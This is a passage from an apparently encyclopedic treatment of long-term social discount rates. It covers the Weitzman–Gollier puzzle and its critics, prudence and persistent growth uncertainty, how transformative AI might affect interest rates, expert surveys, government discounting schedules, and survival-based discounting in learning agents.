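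A referee's report, *Comments on Mark C. Freeman*, objected that Freeman describes planners as risk-neutral but explains many results with curved utility functions. His use of two separate functions answers this objection, since the one for attitudes to risk is a straight line and only the one for attitudes to uneven consumption over time is curved. His example of two investors with identical portfolios is less convincing. The one who knows less about future rates calculates a higher expected future value, although both will end up with the same amount, and Freeman takes this as a weakness of future values. But the less informed investor would also calculate a higher expected present value for a fixed future sum, so the example does not favour either rule.

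In *What's the Rate?*, Traeger (2012) argues that both the falling and the rising rate are correct but measure different things. The falling rate comes from uncertainty about the growth of the whole economy, which makes a guaranteed payoff in the far future more valuable. The rising rate comes from uncertainty about a project's own return. Suppose a project will return either 1% or 7% a year for a century, independently of how the economy does. Each unit invested yields 550 units on average, and a safe project would have to return 6.3% a year to match that. Because the 6.3% is derived from a gamble, using it to discount a safe benefit would be a mistake.

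Uncertainty about a project's return and uncertainty about the economy-wide rate both make long-term investment more attractive. If the economy-wide rate is also uncertain between 1% and 7%, a guaranteed unit in year 100 is worth 0.184 today, so the project's average yield of 550 units is worth about 101, compared with a cost of one unit. This surplus disappears if the project earns the market return, as it did in Gollier's original argument. At 1%, the project yields 2.7 units worth 0.37 each, and at 7% it yields 1,097 units worth 0.0009 each. In both cases, the yield is worth one unit today, the same as the project's cost.

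Traeger also criticises the Gollier–Weitzman solution because weights that change with the horizon could support almost any discounting formula. That would be a serious problem if an analyst could choose the weights freely, but in Gollier and Weitzman's model the weights follow from how much the agent consumes in each scenario.

The three accounts therefore explain the link between interest rates and the value of consumption differently. In Gollier and Weitzman's account, people adjust their consumption to the interest rate, while in Freeman's, consumption is given and the interest rate responds to it. Traeger separates the risk to the economy from the risk to the project. All three support a declining discount rate for a safe benefit when uncertainty about rates persists.

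### Objections to the resolution

Buchholz (2014), in *Discounting in an Uncertain World*, thinks the debate has confused three questions: why the two rules differ, which of them suits a given decision, and what might justify declining rates in general. He explains that the rules differ because they have different targets. The future-value rule gives the amount to invest now to get one euro on average later. The present-value rule gives the average amount one must invest to get one euro for certain. If each euro invested becomes either 1,000 euros or a thousandth of a euro, with equal odds, the first amount is about 0.002 euros and the second is about 500.

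The appropriate target depends on the decision. Buchholz considers the future-value set-up more common, since costs are normally known and returns uncertain. But he thinks the present-value set-up can suit climate policy, where a government may choose a technology now, learn its true cost soon afterwards, and then have to spend whatever is needed to keep greenhouse gases below a fixed limit.

He shows that discount rates can decline even when they are derived from future values, if the decision-maker is averse enough to risk. He assumes that people in year t consume only the proceeds of the investment, and finds the safe return that would give them the same expected utility as the uncertain one. The resulting rate rises with the horizon if η is below 1, stays at the mean if η is 1, and falls if η is above 1. It equals Gollier's original rate when η = 0 and Weitzman's when η = 2, which is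 1.69% at 100 years in the running example. These thresholds differ from those of the Gollier–Weitzman model because the investment here provides all future consumption instead of adding slightly to it.

Buchholz finds the reweighted probabilities ad hoc because no decision theory motivates them. His objection seems right if the formulas are meant to answer his question of why the two rules differ. But they need no further motivation as a way to decide whether to accept a project, because they follow from comparing expected welfare with and without the project.

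The most thorough dissent comes from the economist Szabolcs Szekeres. In *Testing Gollier and Weitzman's Solution of the "Weitzman-Gollier Puzzle"* (Szekeres, 2016), he built a numerical version of Gollier and Weitzman's model with rates of 1% and 5%, a horizon of 200 years and η = 0.8. He confirmed that discounting and compounding both give a rate of 1.76%, but denied that this solves the original puzzle, which concerned people who are indifferent to risk. For them, he argued, the correct discount factor is one divided by the expected growth of a unit invested in the market. Weitzman instead takes the inverse of the growth in each scenario and averages those inverses, which always gives a larger factor. In *The real solution of the Weitzman-Gollier Puzzle* (Szekeres, 2020), he calls the case for declining rates a fallacy for this reason.

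His argument from opportunity cost is the hardest to dismiss. By Weitzman's formula, a guaranteed dollar in 200 years is worth 6.8 cents today. But 6.8 cents invested in the market would grow to $746 on average, so anyone who paid that much for the guaranteed dollar would seem to give up about 99.9% of what the money could have become on average.

But the average of $746 combines two different outcomes. In the 1% scenario, the 6.8 cents grows to 50 cents, which is less than the certain dollar. In the 5% scenario, it grows to about $1,490, but all other capital has also grown 22,000-fold. With logarithmic utility and optimal consumption, an extra dollar in that richer future does about 1/3,000 as much good as in the poorer one. The $1,490 is therefore worth about as much as 50 cents in the poorer future, and the investment gives exactly the same expected welfare as the certain dollar.

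Szekeres's conclusion would hold if a dollar in year 200 did the same good in both scenarios. But people who always valued an extra unit of consumption equally, apart from pure time preference, would put off consuming for as long as possible if the market rate were above δ, and would consume everything at once if it were below δ. The first-order condition could hold only if the market rate equalled δ, in which case the rate would not be uncertain.

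Supporters of declining rates can accept another of Szekeres's points. In a version of his example where investors do not learn the rate before they invest, the safe return they consider as good as the market's falls from 3.13% at 50 years to 1.85% at 500. But a project that is as risky as the market and moves with it must still match the market's expected return, which rises from 3.87% to 4.86% over the same horizons. The declining schedule applies to benefits that are certain, or to uncertain ones that an analyst has first converted into certainty equivalents. Applying it directly to the average payoff of a project that does well only when the economy does would overvalue the project.

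### Which assumptions matter most

The result depends above all on the beneficiaries being richer when returns are high. Suppose instead that the beneficiaries in year 100 would be equally poor in both scenarios, because they own no capital and do not share in growth, and that the government would otherwise invest the same money in the market and give them the proceeds. If those proceeds were too small to change how much an extra dollar helps them, the future-value rule would be right, and the government should pay at most 0.2 cents for each dollar of safe benefit. When the beneficiaries share in the economy's growth, the present-value rule is much closer to correct.

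When consumption is optimal, the discount rate does not depend on how a project is financed. But in Gollier's example with returns of 2% and 8%, optimal consumption would have to jump at once to a level 150% higher under good news than under bad, which he finds unrealistic for a whole society. He therefore also considers an agent that consumes 3.5% of its wealth in the first year whatever the news, after which its consumption shrinks by 1.5% a year under bad news or grows by 4.5% under good. The discount rate at 100 years is then 2.7% if the agent moves all gains and losses to the present and 2.0% if it moves them to year 100. If it consumes less today and more in year 100, the rate is −0.3%. All three rates start near 5%, so they still decline, but their levels depend on who pays and who benefits.

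As with simple averaging, the rate does not decline if each year's return is independent of the others. Gollier showed this for an agent with constant η. In the basic model, once the agent learns that scenario j holds, it discounts at the constant rate r_j.

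## How uncertain growth and risk change the long-run rate

Gollier also derived a declining rate by starting from welfare instead of interest rates. The question is how much good an extra unit of consumption will do in year t, when nobody knows how rich people will be by then.

### Prudence

Suppose a safe project costs one unit today and pays e^(rt) units in year t. As in the simple Ramsey rule, the good that an extra unit does for someone who consumes C is proportional to C^(−η). The discount rate for year t is the return r at which the expected benefit just equals the cost:

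R(t) = δ − (1/t) ln E[(C_t/C_0)^(−η)]

Here E is the average over all possible levels of consumption. Gollier (2011), in *On the Underestimation of the Precautionary Effect in Discounting*, assumes that ln C grows by a normally distributed amount. If each year's growth has mean μ and standard deviation σ, independently of other years, the average is e^(−ημt + ½η²σ²t), which gives a rate of δ + ημ − ½η²σ². Expected consumption grows slightly faster than μ, at g = μ + ½σ², so in terms of g the rate is

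r = δ + ηg − ½η(η+1)σ²

This is the *extended Ramsey rule*. Its last term, the precautionary effect, reflects *prudence*, the tendency to save more when future income becomes less certain. With η = 2, compare someone who will certainly consume 100 units with someone who has equal odds of consuming 50 or 150. An extra unit does four times as much good at 50 as at 100, and 0.44 times as much at 150. On average it does 2.2 times as much good for the second person, although both expect to consume 100. The average is higher because the benefit of an extra unit falls more and more slowly as people grow richer, which is the condition for prudence. Risk aversion requires only that the benefit falls, which would not be enough to raise the average. Both conditions hold for every positive η.

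In a stable economy, uncertainty about growth lowers the discount rate only slightly. For the United States between 1889 and 1978, with g = 1.8% and σ = 3.6%, Gollier gets 3.6% − 0.39% = 3.21% when δ = 0 and η = 2. Across 190 countries between 1969 and 2010, the average reduction was one percentage point. In Liberia, where σ was nearly 20%, the reduction was 11.5 points.

### Growth that stays high or low

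As with interest rates, independent yearly shocks to growth don't make the discount rate decline. They add σ² to the variance of total growth each year, so they lower the rate equally at all horizons. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 3.6%, the standard deviation of ln C is only 0.36 after a century. Uncertainty about average growth builds up faster. If growth will be either 1% or 3% forever, with equal odds, the standard deviation of ln C is 0.01 after one year but 1.0 after a hundred.

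The table works through this case with δ = 0, η = 2 and no yearly shocks.

| Years ahead | Consumption at 1% growth (today = 1) | Consumption at 3% growth | Value of one safe unit | Share of value from slow growth | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.961 | 51% | 4.0% |
| 30 | 1.35 | 2.46 | 0.357 | 77% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 20 | 0.069 | 98% | 2.7% |
| 300 | 20 | 8,100 | 0.0012 | almost 100% | 2.2% |

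The Ramsey rate is 2% if growth is slow and 6% if it is fast, so an extra unit of consumption in year 100 does about 55 times as much good in the slow-growth future as in the fast one. Slow growth therefore accounts for nearly all of the unit's expected value. The arithmetic is the same as Weitzman's, and as in Freeman's model, the probabilities need no adjustment.

Cropper and colleagues add yearly shocks of 3.6% to this example. The shocks lower the rate by another quarter of a percentage point at every horizon. With them included, the rate falls from 3.8% today to 2% after 300 years. France's 2005 schedule is loosely based on a similar calculation, with δ = 1%, η = 2, a one-third chance of 0.5% growth and a two-thirds chance of 2% growth. Its forward rate is 4% for thirty years and 2% after that.

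The limit depends on the worst growth rate the analyst considers possible. If average growth followed a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the 1% and 3% pair, the discount rate would fall to 2% at 100 years and zero at 200 years, then turn negative, because a normal distribution always includes some chance of permanent decline.

A temporary shock to growth can also affect later years. *Discounting with fat-tailed economic growth* (Gollier 2008) assumes that a fraction φ of each year's deviation from average growth carries over to the next. In the long run, this multiplies the precautionary effect by 1/(1−φ)². At φ = 0.3, a typical American estimate, the effect roughly doubles, from a quarter of a percentage point to half a point. Most of that change comes within a few years, so it cannot explain a decline over centuries. Cropper and colleagues cite a British estimate of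 φ = 0.9, which would multiply the effect by 100, but that estimate comes from smoothed data with much smaller shocks.

Gollier shows that gamma discounting, which averages discount factors across possible interest rates, gives rates that are too high when growth is persistent. A bad shock then makes people poorer and also lowers later interest rates, but the averaging accounts only for the lower rates.

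No country's record is long enough to show how persistent growth is, so Gollier's 2011 paper treats the records of all 190 countries as possible futures for any one of them. This raises the precautionary effect to 3.8 percentage points, which leaves a rate of 0.7% beyond forty years. That rate looks too low for a rich country, because the method assumes Americans are as likely to repeat Liberia's record as their own. It is more reasonable for climate change, which will do much of its damage in countries with unstable growth.

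### Projects that pay off when the economy does well

The declining rate applies to benefits that are certain. A new motorway, by contrast, is most useful if the economy has grown quickly, which is when an extra unit of benefit does the least good. Its expected benefits therefore need a higher discount rate. Millner and Heal give the standard adjustment:

project rate = safe rate + βησ²

β measures how strongly the payoff moves with consumption. It is 0 if the two are unrelated, 1 if they rise and fall in proportion, and negative if the project pays most in bad times, as insurance does. The variance σ² is again per year, but measured over the whole period up to the payoff. Millner and Heal point out that spreading a project's risk over millions of taxpayers lets governments ignore it only if the payoff is unrelated to the wider economy. Some economists have argued that governments can ignore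 project risk because this spreading makes each share negligible.

*Evaluation of long-dated assets* (Gollier, 2016) shows that uncertainty about average growth lowers the safe rate and raises the risk premium. In the example with growth of 1% or 3%, the two effects cancel exactly when β is 1, so the project's rate is 4% at every horizon. At 100 years, this is the sum of a 2.7% safe rate and a premium of 1.3 points. If β is 2, the project's rate rises from 4.0% at one year to 5.3% at 100.

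Economists disagree even on the sign of β for climate policy. Gollier argues that cutting emissions has a fairly large positive β, so its discount rate should rise with the horizon. Millner and Heal describe a model by the economist Stefano Giglio and colleagues that treats climate change as a rare disaster. In that model, cutting emissions works as insurance, and its discount rate still rises with the horizon but is always below the safe rate.

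For property, market prices suggest that the decline outweighs the premium. In Britain and Singapore, buyers can own a home outright or lease it for a century or more, and the price difference is what they pay for the years after the lease ends. Giglio and colleagues found that property returned about 6% a year on average, but that buyers discounted benefits more than a century away at only 2.6%. Because property is risky, the researchers treat 2.6% as an upper limit on the long-run safe rate.

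In *The valuation of long term investments and sustainable development*, Gollier recommends a safe rate of twice expected growth for horizons under 20 years and 0% for horizons beyond 100 years. He adds a risk premium, multiplied by the project's β, that rises from 1% to 3%. With expected growth of 2%, the discount rate for a project with a β of 1 would fall from 5% to 3%, while the rate for a project with a β of 2 would stay at 6%.

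### Advanced AI

Estimates from past growth may be a poor guide if advanced AI changes the economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the prospect of such AI should raise real interest rates, whether people expect it to turn out well or badly. People who expect to be much richer will save less or borrow against their future income, and people who expect to die have little reason to save. Both reduce the supply of savings, which raises interest rates. In the Ramsey rule, faster growth raises g, while extinction risk adds a hazard rate to δ. Their threshold for transformative AI is growth of 30% a year, which implies a real rate of 31% if η = 1 and δ = 1%.

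Actual rates were nowhere near that. In their original January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. How long any rise in rates would last depends on the kind of growth. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Federal Reserve blog, a one-time jump in productive capacity would raise the natural rate of interest only during the transition, while a lasting acceleration in growth would raise it permanently.

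But the figure of 31% assumes that explosive growth is certain. If δ = 0, η = 2 and growth is 2% a year, the safe rate is 4%. A 10% chance of 30% growth instead would raise the 30-year rate only to 4.35%, because a boom can at most make a future unit of consumption worthless. A 10% chance of extinction within the thirty years would have the same effect. If there is a 10% chance of the boom and a 10% chance that consumption shrinks by 2% a year, the 30-year rate falls to 1.9%, even though expected consumption is far higher than under steady 2% growth. Chow and colleagues accept that uncertainty can lower rates in this way. An ordinary 30-year yield is therefore compatible with a substantial chance of transformative AI.

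One study compared forecasters' ten-year growth expectations with yields on inflation-linked bonds. Each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. The figure was 0.2 points in a larger set of countries, with real rates estimated from ordinary bonds. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates. These results support the view that higher expected growth raises real rates, but they come from periods of ordinary growth and are weak evidence about growth of 30%.

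Most of the evidence on how people respond to extinction risk comes from risks to individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Evidence on dangers that everyone shares is weaker. Chow and colleagues report correlations between fear of nuclear war and saving during the Cold War, but some are positive and others negative.

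They also list exceptions to the growth argument. Rates need not rise if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, or if new goods keep extra consumption valuable. Extinction risk would still raise rates in these cases. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objected that economic growth is not a single thing. According to Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), the June 2026 version of the paper keeps the main argument and finds that medium-term real rates are higher where expected and actual growth are higher.

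A more serious challenge is that the safe rate may depend on who receives the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to near zero. Workers without access to risky investments fear for their wages and put more into safe assets, which lowers the return on those assets. But an earlier model of his gave one-year rates of 10–16%, because people raced to build wealth before AI replaced their labour. In Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

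So far, news about AI has tended to lower yields. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases where forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus began to expect general AI sooner. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) found that estimates of the long-run real rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 points in three-day windows around AI news.

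In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be an odd response to faster progress. Companies seem to expect growth. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

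An alternative explanation is that AI makes government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the fundamental value of US government debt. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no strong change in the cost of insuring against a US default around the releases. Maresca's explanation would matter more for discounting. If yields fall because people who live on wages expect to become poorer, a safe benefit to those people should be discounted at a low rate even while the economy is booming.

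## What expert surveys found and how to combine the answers

Besides simple examples and records of interest rates and growth, candidate rates can come from asking economists. In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) asked 2,160 economists for a rate and averaged their discount factors, just as he had earlier averaged over possible futures. The effective rate fell considerably over time, even if every economist believed in a constant one. But economists may disagree because they hold different values or because they make different forecasts, and the right way to combine their answers depends on the reason.

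### Weitzman's survey

Weitzman emailed economists with doctorates and asked which real interest rate they would use to discount the expected costs and benefits of projects to counter climate change. He wanted quick professional judgements, and Freeman and Groom note that his message included phrases such as "gut feeling" and "off the top of your head". The answers ranged from −3% to 27%, with a mean of 3.96%, a median of 3% and a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points.

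The distribution of answers looked much like a gamma distribution. Freeman and Groom fit one to the positive answers and get α = 2.54 and β = 63.08. With these values, the formulas for gamma discounting give this schedule.

| Years ahead | Average rate | Forward rate | Value of one unit | Value at a constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 3.96% | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| 30 | 3.29% | 2.73% | 0.372 | 0.301 |
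| 100 | 2.41% | 1.56% | 0.090 | 0.018 |
| 400 | 1.27% | 0.55% | 0.006 | about 1 in 9 million |

The far end of the schedule depends heavily on how the analyst treats a few unusual answers. Someone who answers −3% values one unit in 400 years at about 163,000 units today. If we averaged the discount factors of all 2,160 economists directly, that one answer would make the unit worth at least 75 units today, whatever the others answered. A gamma distribution avoids this result because it allows only positive rates and so excludes the negative answers that cause it.

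### What specialists recommend

In 2014, Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 people who had published on social discounting in leading economics journals. They analysed 197 replies, of which 181 gave a discount rate. Unlike Weitzman, they asked specifically about risk-adjusted benefits more than a century away. They also asked for each part of the Ramsey rule separately.

The recommended rates ranged from 0% to 10%, with a mean of 2.27% and a median of 2%. For pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and the highest answer was 8%. Only 38% of the specialists chose 0.1% or less. Drupp and colleagues therefore reject a claim by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that experts broadly agree on a rate at or near zero. The median for η was 1, and the mean forecast for growth was 1.7% a year.

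Few specialists seem to have used the simple Ramsey rule to set their recommended rate. When Drupp and colleagues put each person's own figures into δ + ηg, the mean was 3.48%, well above the mean recommendation. Only 36 people recommended the rate their own figures implied. Prudence about uncertain growth could explain why many recommended a lower one. But if yearly shocks to growth are independent, the standard deviation of growth would typically have to be about 10% to explain the whole gap, compared with the 3.6% Gollier used for the United States. Specialists who mentioned uncertainty, declining rates or the growing scarcity of environmental goods in their comments also recommended lower rates, so these considerations probably explain some of the rest.

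The specialists agreed more when asked for a range of rates they could accept. Of them, 77% would accept 2%, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Only 58% would accept Stern's 1.4%, and 31% would accept Nordhaus's 4.5%. This makes 2% a reasonable compromise if a government needs a single number. The survey covered only one long-term rate, so it does not settle whether the rate should decline.

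It also doesn't settle whether economists are the right people to ask about the ethical parts of the rate. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, put the same questions to 46 philosophers who had written on discounting. Of the 29 who replied, only 15 gave numbers. Their mean recommendation was again 2.27%, with a median of 2.4%, and all but one of those who gave a range would accept 2%.

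The two groups reached similar rates for somewhat different reasons. Among the philosophers who answered the question on pure time preference, 64% set it at zero, compared with 25% of the economists. The philosophers also thought justice should count for more in setting the rate, relative to market returns, than the economists did. Yet half of the philosophers recommended exactly the interest rate they had forecast, compared with 27% of the economists. In their comments, many philosophers objected to adding up discounted welfare at all. One proposed an η of zero for wrongful harm to future people, such as climate change, and 1.5 for everything else. With so few numerical answers, the identical means are weak evidence that philosophers in general would agree on 2%.

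### Risk and time horizon

Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2022), in *The Discounting Premium Puzzle*, surveyed a broader group. In early 2021 they emailed 5,392 highly ranked economists from all fields and asked whether governments should adjust the discount rate for a project's risk. Of the 948 who answered, 76% said yes. Most knew little about social discounting, and those who completed the survey rated their familiarity with it at an average of about 3.9 out of 10.

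Respondents who favoured adjusting for risk made surprisingly small adjustments. On average they recommended 3.38% for railways and 2.79% for health care, a gap of 0.6 percentage points. In American data, when the economy grows by 1%, the output of railways rises by about 2.3% and that of hospitals falls by about 0.3%. These responses to growth are the sectors' βs, and if each unit of β added 2 percentage points to the discount rate, the gap would be about 5.2 points. For climate damage, the respondents recommended almost the same rate as for a certain benefit, which suggests that they saw little risk to adjust for or had other reasons to keep the rate low.

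Among the economists who opposed adjusting for risk, the mean rate was 2.53% for benefits in 10 years and 2.26% for benefits in 100 years, and about 42% gave the same rate for both. The schedule fitted to Weitzman's survey falls by 1.3 percentage points over the same range. Most of that decline therefore seems to come from averaging over people who disagree, since few individuals appear to want such a steep decline.

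| Survey | People who gave a rate | What the rate was for | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weitzman | 2,160 economists | Climate projects | 3.96% | 3% |
| Drupp and colleagues | 181 specialists | Riskless benefits after 100 years | 2.27% | 2% |
| Nesje and colleagues | At most 15 philosophers | Riskless benefits after 100 years | 2.27% | 2.4% |
| Gollier and colleagues | 349 economists | A certain benefit in 10 years | 2.30% | 2% |
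| Gollier and colleagues | 323 economists | Climate damage | 2.28% | 2% |

The later surveys all have means close to 2.3%. Part of the drop since Weitzman's survey probably reflects lower interest rates and growth expectations. Gollier and colleagues add that much of the earlier disagreement may have been about how risky climate projects are, a question the specialists' survey excluded.

### Value judgements or forecasts

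Freeman and Groom argue that Weitzman's question was ambiguous. Economists could have read it as asking for a forecast of market returns, because it mentioned an "interest rate", or as asking about fairness between generations, because it concerned climate change. These readings would produce different kinds of answers, and the same spread of answers would justify very different discount rate schedules depending on which kind they were.

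If every answer was an ethical judgement, asking more people would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not reduce it. Freeman and Groom accept that a planner might in that case average the discount factors, and they describe a model by Elyès Jouini and colleagues that could support this. In the model, experts with logarithmic utility trade consumption at different dates. The impatient experts buy more consumption now and the patient ones buy more for later, so the patient ones largely determine the long-run rate.

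Each expert's weight in this model is proportional to wealth multiplied by δ. Weitzman's equal weights are correct only if that product is the same for everyone, so an expert with half the δ of another would have to be twice as rich. This is awkward for a survey of ethical views, because an expert whose δ is close to zero would have almost no influence without enormous wealth. A planner could instead adopt the median answer, which majority voting would produce in simple cases. For Weitzman's survey, the median gives a constant rate of 3%. One unit in 400 years would then be worth about a thousandth of what it is worth under the fitted schedule.

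Now suppose that each economist was trying to forecast the same thing, the average riskless interest rate from now until the benefit arrives. One day that rate will be known, and some forecasts will turn out to have been closer than others. Different forecasts can each contain useful information, and their errors partly cancel when we average them. If the n forecasts are independent and unbiased, with mean m and standard deviation σ, the error in their average has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. Averaging the discount factors over this smaller uncertainty gives

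R(t) = m − ½σ²t/n

With 2,160 independent forecasts and a σ of 2.94%, the average rate at 400 years is less than 0.01 percentage points below the starting rate, even though the individual answers are as far apart as before.

Economists read the same papers and use the same data, so their forecasts are not fully independent. Freeman and Groom allow for this by asking how many independent forecasts would contain as much information as the whole survey. Even if the number is only 12, the rate at 400 years is 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under gamma discounting. The table shows how this changes the present value of several long-term costs and benefits.

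| Cost or benefit | Gamma discounting | Survey worth 12 independent forecasts | Constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from one ton of carbon | $15.93 | $5.35 | $5.71 |
| Decommissioning nuclear plants, starting 50 years later | £13.4 billion | £4.9 billion | £5.3 billion |
| First phase of the HS2 railway | £21.0 billion | £12.9 billion | £14.0 billion |
| Decommissioning nuclear plants that have already closed | £45.0 billion | £37.6 billion | £39.1 billion |

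Treating the experts' answers as forecasts cuts the social cost of carbon to a third of its value under gamma discounting. It has much less effect on the present value of spending on plants that have already closed, because much of that spending comes soon.

The spread of individual forecasts is indeed the wrong measure of uncertainty about their average, but the 2,160 answers may be equivalent to fewer than 12 independent ones. In Freeman and Groom's calculation, forecasts close together in the ranking are strongly correlated, while those far apart are almost independent. If every pair of forecasts had the same correlation, a correlation of only 0.08 would make the answers equivalent to 12 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.5 would make them equivalent to two. Averaging two independent draws from the fitted gamma distribution still gives a rate of 1.8% at 400 years.

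The surveys suggest that shared errors can be large. Weitzman's mean had a standard error of only 0.06 percentage points if the answers were independent. Two decades later, the mean rate for climate damage in Gollier and colleagues' survey was 1.7 points lower. The samples and questions differed, but if both groups were forecasting a similar long-run average, at least one group's mean was probably wrong by much more than its standard error. A survey cannot reveal an error that all its respondents share, so long records of interest rates and growth are better evidence of how uncertain the forecasts should be.

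Most answers probably mix values and forecasts. In Drupp and colleagues' survey, 80% of specialists thought that a government should consider both. Freeman and Groom recommend a mixed approach because even an ethical answer may rely on a forecast of growth. As a rough illustration, a gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the specialists' answers on pure time preference (δ) alone gives an average δ that falls from 1.1% to 0.6% over a century. The same calculation on their overall recommended rates gives a fall from 2.3% to 1.5%. Separating the ethical disagreement from the forecasts thus leaves a smaller decline than averaging the full answers would.

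### Why groups reverse their plans

If the disagreement is about values, averaging creates another problem. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv studied groups whose members have different constant discount rates but must share the same stream of benefits. They proved that a group that uses the same rule for every decision cannot combine these preferences in a time-consistent way if it respects unanimous preferences and does not simply follow one member.

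Suppose a group has two members, one who discounts at 1% and one who discounts at 7%, and gives their discount factors equal weight. It can choose 100 units of benefit in year 50 or 200 units in year 80. Today the earlier benefit is worth 31.8 units on average and the later one 45.3, so the group plans to wait. When it reconsiders in year 50, the 100 units are available immediately, while the 200 units are still thirty years away and worth only 86.3, so the group takes the 100 units.

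Both members keep the same preferences throughout, the patient one for waiting and the impatient one for the earlier benefit. Today, the impatient member values both options so little that the patient member's preference decides the group's choice. By year 50, the earlier benefit is immediate and the impatient member values it highly, and the group gives that view equal weight again.

The group could keep to its plan by carrying forward the weights implied by its first decision. This fixed-date schedule would be time-consistent, but by year 50 the patient member would have about twenty times as much weight as the impatient one. A committee of new people would have little reason to accept those weights.

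Always using the median member's rate would also prevent reversals, because it means following one member. Majority voting gives the same result when the choice is between single benefits at two dates. But Jackson and Yariv showed that votes on longer streams of benefits can cycle, with a majority preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Schedules that governments use

Britain introduced declining rates in 2003. According to HM Treasury, its previous rules used 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Since 2018, officials have excluded costs and benefits beyond 125 years from these calculations. The 3.5% starting rate combined a δ of 0.5%, an η of 1, expected growth of 2% and 1% for catastrophic risk.

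Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, recommended lower rates and a flatter decline.

| Years ahead | Previous forward rate | Recommended for most projects | Recommended for social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |

Social insurance here means projects that help most in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics. For most projects, the recommended rates would raise the present value of £1 received in a century from about 5p to 8p. The starting rate of 3% consists of a safe rate of 2% and a risk premium of 1%, which replaces the old allowance for catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom arrived at the safe rate by comparing an updated Ramsey calculation with bond yields, other countries' guidance and a new survey. Beyond 125 years, they would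 stop using standard discount rates and analyse the effects on welfare directly, because small errors in the rate compound over such long periods.

The recommended decline in the discount rate was made flatter after an analysis of British consumption from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary variations in growth were too small and too brief to lower the long-run rate much. The rate fell substantially only if growth might settle into a different pattern for a long time. Many respondents to the new survey expected growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. With the recommended η of 1.25, that fall would lower the discount rate by about 0.6 percentage points even if it were certain. The recommended decline is 0.75 points, so much of it could reflect slower expected growth as well as uncertainty.

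On 28 October 2026, HM Treasury revised the discounting rules in *The Green Book* (2013), its manual for assessing public spending. The University of York (2026) reports that the government cut the headline rate to 3% and will reassess the discount rate every five years. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

The recommended schedule counts years from the date of the assessment, so it is a sliding schedule and can produce the same kind of reversal as the two-member group. Suppose a safe project would cost £1 in 40 years and pay £1.70, after any adjustment for risk, in 60 years. For simplicity, this example uses the standard rates. An official assessing the project today would discount the twenty years between the two dates at 2.5% and find the benefit worth £1.04 when the cost falls due. An official who repeated the assessment in 40 years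 would use 3%, value the benefit at 94p and reject the project.

France's 2005 schedule also declined with time. Norway and Denmark had adopted declining schedules by 2014, according to Freeman and Groom. By 2022, according to Gollier and colleagues, France was the only country that adjusted discount rates to each project's estimated β. It added a risk premium of 2% times β to a safe rate of 1.2%, so a project with a β of 1 had a rate of 3.2%, and one with a β of 2 had a rate of 5.2%.

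The 2003 US guidance for assessing regulations, Circular A-4, used constant discount rates of 3% and 7%. In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget replaced these with a default rate of 2% and allowed lower rates for effects in the distant future. In January 2025, an executive order required the office to revoke the new version and restore the old one. At a constant rate of 2%, a benefit 100 years away keeps about 14% of its value, compared with 5% at a rate of 3% and about 0.1% at 7%.

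## Uncertain survival as a source of discounting in learning agents

A learning agent's task may end before later rewards arrive, which gives the agent a reason to discount them even though it usually has no interest rate or growth forecast to use. It should discount exponentially if it knows the chance of the task ending, but if it is unsure of that chance, its discount rate declines for the same reason as with uncertain interest rates. Surviving gives the agent evidence about the risk, and its plans stay stable if it uses that evidence.

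### Known and unknown hazards

Suppose an agent cares equally about all rewards, but its task has a 1% chance of ending after each step. It gets the second reward with probability 0.99 and the third with probability 0.99², so its expected total is the usual discounted sum with γ = 0.99. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show that this holds for every policy (rule for choosing actions), so the agent should behave as if it faced no risk but had a discount factor of 0.99. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) = 100 steps, is the expected length of the task.

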